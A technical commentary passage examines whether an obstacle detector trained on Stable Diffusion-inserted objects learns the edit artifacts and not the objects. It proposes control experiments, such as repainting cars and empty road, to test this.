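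Restoring failed edits doesn't remove the traces around successful ones. For a small object, the method enlarges a 128×128-pixel crop to 512×512 for Stable Diffusion. If the whole crop goes back into the photograph, the road around the penguin has been resized twice and passed through the model's decoder. The detector could learn to detect the square of slightly altered road. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the new object would prevent this, but the object would still carry the decoder's trace, and there might be a seam along its outline.

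Real obstacles have no such traces, so the results on them show that the detector doesn't depend on traces alone, though it may still rely on them in part. On LostAndFound, average precision fell from 36.1% after the first pass through the training data to 27.5% after the fourth, while performance on known classes improved. The detector may have been learning the traces more thoroughly, or adapting to the cameras and streets in its training photographs.

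Ilyas and colleagues report no control for whether the detector responds to the edit itself, although the failed edits suggest a good one. A developer could take photographs that the detector hasn't seen and use Stable Diffusion to replace cars with other cars, with the same crops and resizing. If the detector labels the repainted cars as outliers more often than the untouched ones, it is responding to the edit. With 1,300 cars of each kind, the margin of error for each rate would be below three percentage points. Repainting empty road as empty road would show whether an edit can trigger a detection without an object.

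If either control reveals a problem, the developer could add the repainted cars and road to the training set with their correct labels, so that an edited region is no longer a reliable sign of an outlier. The developer could also train a second detector on photographed objects pasted into the same places, which would provide the missing comparison with natural outliers. Pasted objects also have seams, but they lack the traces left by the decoder.
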